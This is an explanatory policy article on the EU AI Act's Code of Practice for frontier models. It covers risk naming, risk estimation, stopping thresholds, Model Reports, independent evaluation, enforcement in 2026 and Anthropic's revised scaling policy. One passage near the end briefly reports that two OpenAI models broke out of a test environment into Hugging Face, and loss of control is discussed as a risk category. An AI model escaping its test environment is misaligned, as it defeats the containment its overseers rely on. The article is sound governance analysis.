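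In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), SaferAI's Henry Papadatos wrote that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume a company that follows the Code is obeying the Act. This may be slightly too strong, since according to the Code's third draft, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies still have much more reason to follow the Code than to follow NIST's profile or fill in the OECD's form, because ignoring those carries no penalty.

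The Code has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. SaferAI's concerns fall almost entirely under the last, which covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The chairs who wrote the chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

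### How the Code was made

The process started with a public consultation that closed in September 2024 and drew 427 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, chose independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, one of the GovAI researchers who had responded to NIST. They invited written feedback on each draft and received 354 responses to the first and 336 to the second. They also met national governments and members of the European Parliament, and held separate workshops for AI companies. The Commission published the final version in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

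Malcolm Murray represented SaferAI in the working group on risk governance. Papadatos says he gave feedback through the public process, which gathered input from more than 1,400 stakeholders. A search found no text of SaferAI's written feedback, so its requests are unknown.

Campos (2025) went through the final text commitment by commitment in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk he gave that August, after the drafting was over. The talk therefore shows what he valued in the Code, not what SaferAI had asked for. He said the Code had largely improved on SaferAI's own risk management framework. The two are certainly similar, but he also pointed out that the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries use much the same cycle of identifying, analysing and reducing risks, so the chairs could easily have taken it from there.

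### Naming the risks

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to cover four risks by default: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Signatories also have to look for other risks and develop "appropriate" scenarios for how each one could lead to harm.

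Before this, Campos said, companies had covered whichever risks they liked. He thought Google DeepMind might be the only one that covered all the usual risks, but he wasn't sure. Papadatos said, for example, that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control.

Campos cared more about the scenarios. He said that companies other than Meta almost never published any, and that they referred to biological threats in general without writing even ten lines about what they had in mind, which made their thresholds hard to criticise. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once its model scores 60% on a biology test. Whether that is too late depends on who the company is worried about, such as a lone student or a trained virologist.

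The Code should help regulators with this, because signatories report the results of their risk modelling to the AI Office. It helps outside critics less, because companies decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and they don't have to publish them in full.

Critics also disagreed about how many risks the Code should cover. The first draft listed six and suggested that companies consider others, including effects on human agency and on society as a whole. In their comment *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, argued that this was far too broad and that nobody knows how to measure a model's effect on "society as a whole", least of all before release. They wanted to keep five risks that developers can test for in advance, and to add others only if they were extreme, such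 as those causing the equivalent of more than $10 billion in damage.

The final text adopted much of this. It removed large-scale discrimination from the default list of risks and placed automated AI research under loss of control. But companies must still consider fundamental rights and society as a whole when they look for further risks.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticized this narrowing. She said the safeguards in the third draft had been "considerably diluted" since the first, partly because it covered fewer risks. The narrower list is probably better for preventing catastrophes, since a company can test for everything on it before release, but it is worse for people harmed in ways that become visible only once a model is in wide use.

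Marcus also thought the draft mostly collected what companies already did or had promised to do, so it would help them comply with the law without really raising standards. Campos thought the final text did raise them, and risk estimation was one of his main examples.

### What a range tells a regulator

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Campos suspected that some companies had already done this privately, but said none published the results, for public relations reasons.

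Campos gave the example of a company that expects that, with its planned safeguards, the chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1% and 10%. He didn't give a period, but suppose it is a year.

A range of 1% to 10% a year is wide, but a regulator could still use it. If the regulator's limit were 0.1% a year, the model would fail, because even the low end is ten times that. If the limit were 20%, the model would pass. If it were 5%, which falls inside the range, the regulator would have to ask which assumptions account for the difference between 1% and 10%, and whether another safeguard would bring down the high end.

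The AI Office also receives estimates from every signatory, so it can work out the total risk, which no single company could do from its own figures. If five companies each reported this range and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be between about 5% and 41%.

A regulator could do none of this with "moderate", the Code's own example of an acceptable estimate. In his talk, Campos described the Code as requiring orders of magnitude or intervals, but the requirement is weaker than that because the text also allows purely qualitative scores. It may get stricter, because signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art. Campos thought that if researchers developed a better method, the AI Office might ask companies to use it within 8 to 12 months. SaferAI has an interest in this because it develops such methods.

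### Deciding when to stop

A signatory must set measurable risk tiers in its safety framework, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate what a model can do. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

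Campos thought this was close to what companies already did, except that they now had to do it for every risk. No company had systematically announced in advance the test score, such as 70%, at which it would stop. Some policies also had gaps in their promises to stop. Anthropic's allowed temporary safeguards if the planned ones weren't ready, and Campos thought, without being certain, that xAI's contained no promise to stop.

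Companies still choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they choose in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. Setting the limit in advance addresses part of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about NIST's framework, but the people exposed to the risk still have no vote on that limit. Papadatos accepted that regulators couldn't yet set thresholds for every risk, and wanted future rules to work towards such thresholds.

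The Code also requires companies to define their tiers by capabilities, with risk estimates optional. SaferAI's framework instead starts from a risk tolerance and derives the test score from it. Companies following the Code must still justify why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, so they can't avoid considering risk tolerance altogether.

The tiers can change, because a company can revise its framework if it records how and why. Campos gave an example of how this can go wrong. Ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the definition of its ASL-3 safety standard so that it no longer covered theft by insiders. Anthropic said it had changed its mind about the risk, but Campos suspected that it also wasn't ready to meet the old definition. The Code requires signatories to protect against insider threats, which should make this particular change harder.

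A bigger gap, according to Papadatos, is that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. The Code therefore does not apply if a company keeps a dangerous model for its own AI research. He considered this a serious problem for loss of control, because much of that risk comes from models that companies use internally.

### Model Reports and outside testing

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report covers why the risks are acceptable, what would invalidate that justification, and how the model performed in its evaluations. The AI Office may allow a company acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the main justification without delay. Companies had previously been much later with their documentation. Campos cited Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's deep research tool, both released well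 before their model cards.

Campos especially liked the requirement to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Regulators can see what the model did without the company having to hand over everything. When an audience member asked how anyone would know the samples were random, he admitted that a company could cheat, but thought one that did so systematically would probably get caught.

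Brundage and Ball wanted to drop the separate reports. They thought the first draft left it unclear when companies should publish them, and that companies could add what they had learned to their frameworks instead. The final text specifies the timing. The reports also seem worth keeping, since a framework is a general policy and a regulator judging a release needs evidence about the specific model.

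Papadatos wrote that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, but the European Commission's text requires this only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Campos doubted that the summaries would include risk estimates.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A model is exempt if it is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. A company is also exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Marcus welcomed the third draft's tightening of these exceptions.

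After release, companies must give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They can't retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Campos said evaluators had previously had very little bargaining power, because a company could stop working with anyone who was too critical. These terms look like an improvement, since SaferAI's study of twelve company policies had found none that promised evaluators freedom to publish.

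### Responsibility inside the company

The part of the Code on responsibility within companies surprised Campos most, because he thought it departed furthest from existing practice. Signatories have to divide responsibility among risk owners, an executive who monitors the process, a board committee or similar body, and auditors. SaferAI's framework has almost the same structure, which is in Murray's area. But the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these measures reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries, so SaferAI wasn't the only possible source. The Commission published the report in October to help companies interpret the requirements, and included a detailed checklist.

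Campos said that whistleblower protection was in the first three drafts of the Code but not the fourth. He guessed that it was removed because a large company objected. The final text mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Even Brundage and Ball, who wanted a lighter Code, had asked for stronger protection than the first draft offered.

### Enforcement in 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed the code by the time of Campos's talk, and Meta had not. When asked what effects he expected, Campos guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026, but said the AI Office would have to give the real answer.

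His guess was too early if he meant commitments the AI Office could enforce, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

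A search found no count showing whether companies were voluntarily meeting 75% of the commitments. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company policies with the Code's measures on stopping, responsibilities and resources, but these are a small part of the Code, and a policy doesn't show what a company does in practice.

The AI Office may also struggle to check compliance. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. Papadatos worried that fines might not deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. The threat of losing access to the European market would probably deter them more.

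In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, so a blog post could come first without breaking the rule. The duty also might not apply to models that aren't on the market. Either way, the AI Office was not getting the early information that Campos had hoped incident reporting would provide. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which may help.

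### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, it released a third version without that promise (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

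The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by state-level attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

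One of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave is a problem for anyone who wants measurable thresholds. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and more powerful models are available by the time a longer laboratory study is finished. Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution in such cases, which is roughly what the Code's safety margin calls for.

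Anthropic also argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund found this fairly persuasive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They liked its new Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models, a category Papadatos said the Code misses. But they worried that other companies would weaken their promises too, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk would attract much less attention than a pause.

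Anthropic withdrew its voluntary commitment to stop after about two and a half years, before reaching the levels at which stopping would have been most costly. This supports SaferAI's case for regulation. Williams and Freund similarly argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for binding rules.

The Code's stopping rule applies to Anthropic and its main competitors, and it makes no exception for a company whose rival is careless. But each company defines acceptable risk for itself, and the text doesn't clearly prevent one from arguing that a risk is acceptable because other models already pose it. Brundage and Ball had recommended judging models by the risk they add to what is already available. The Code does this in places, for example by exempting a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is free to download.

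Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so changing the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't release the company from the Code. The new policy no longer mentions cyber operations or nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which signatories to the Code must cover.
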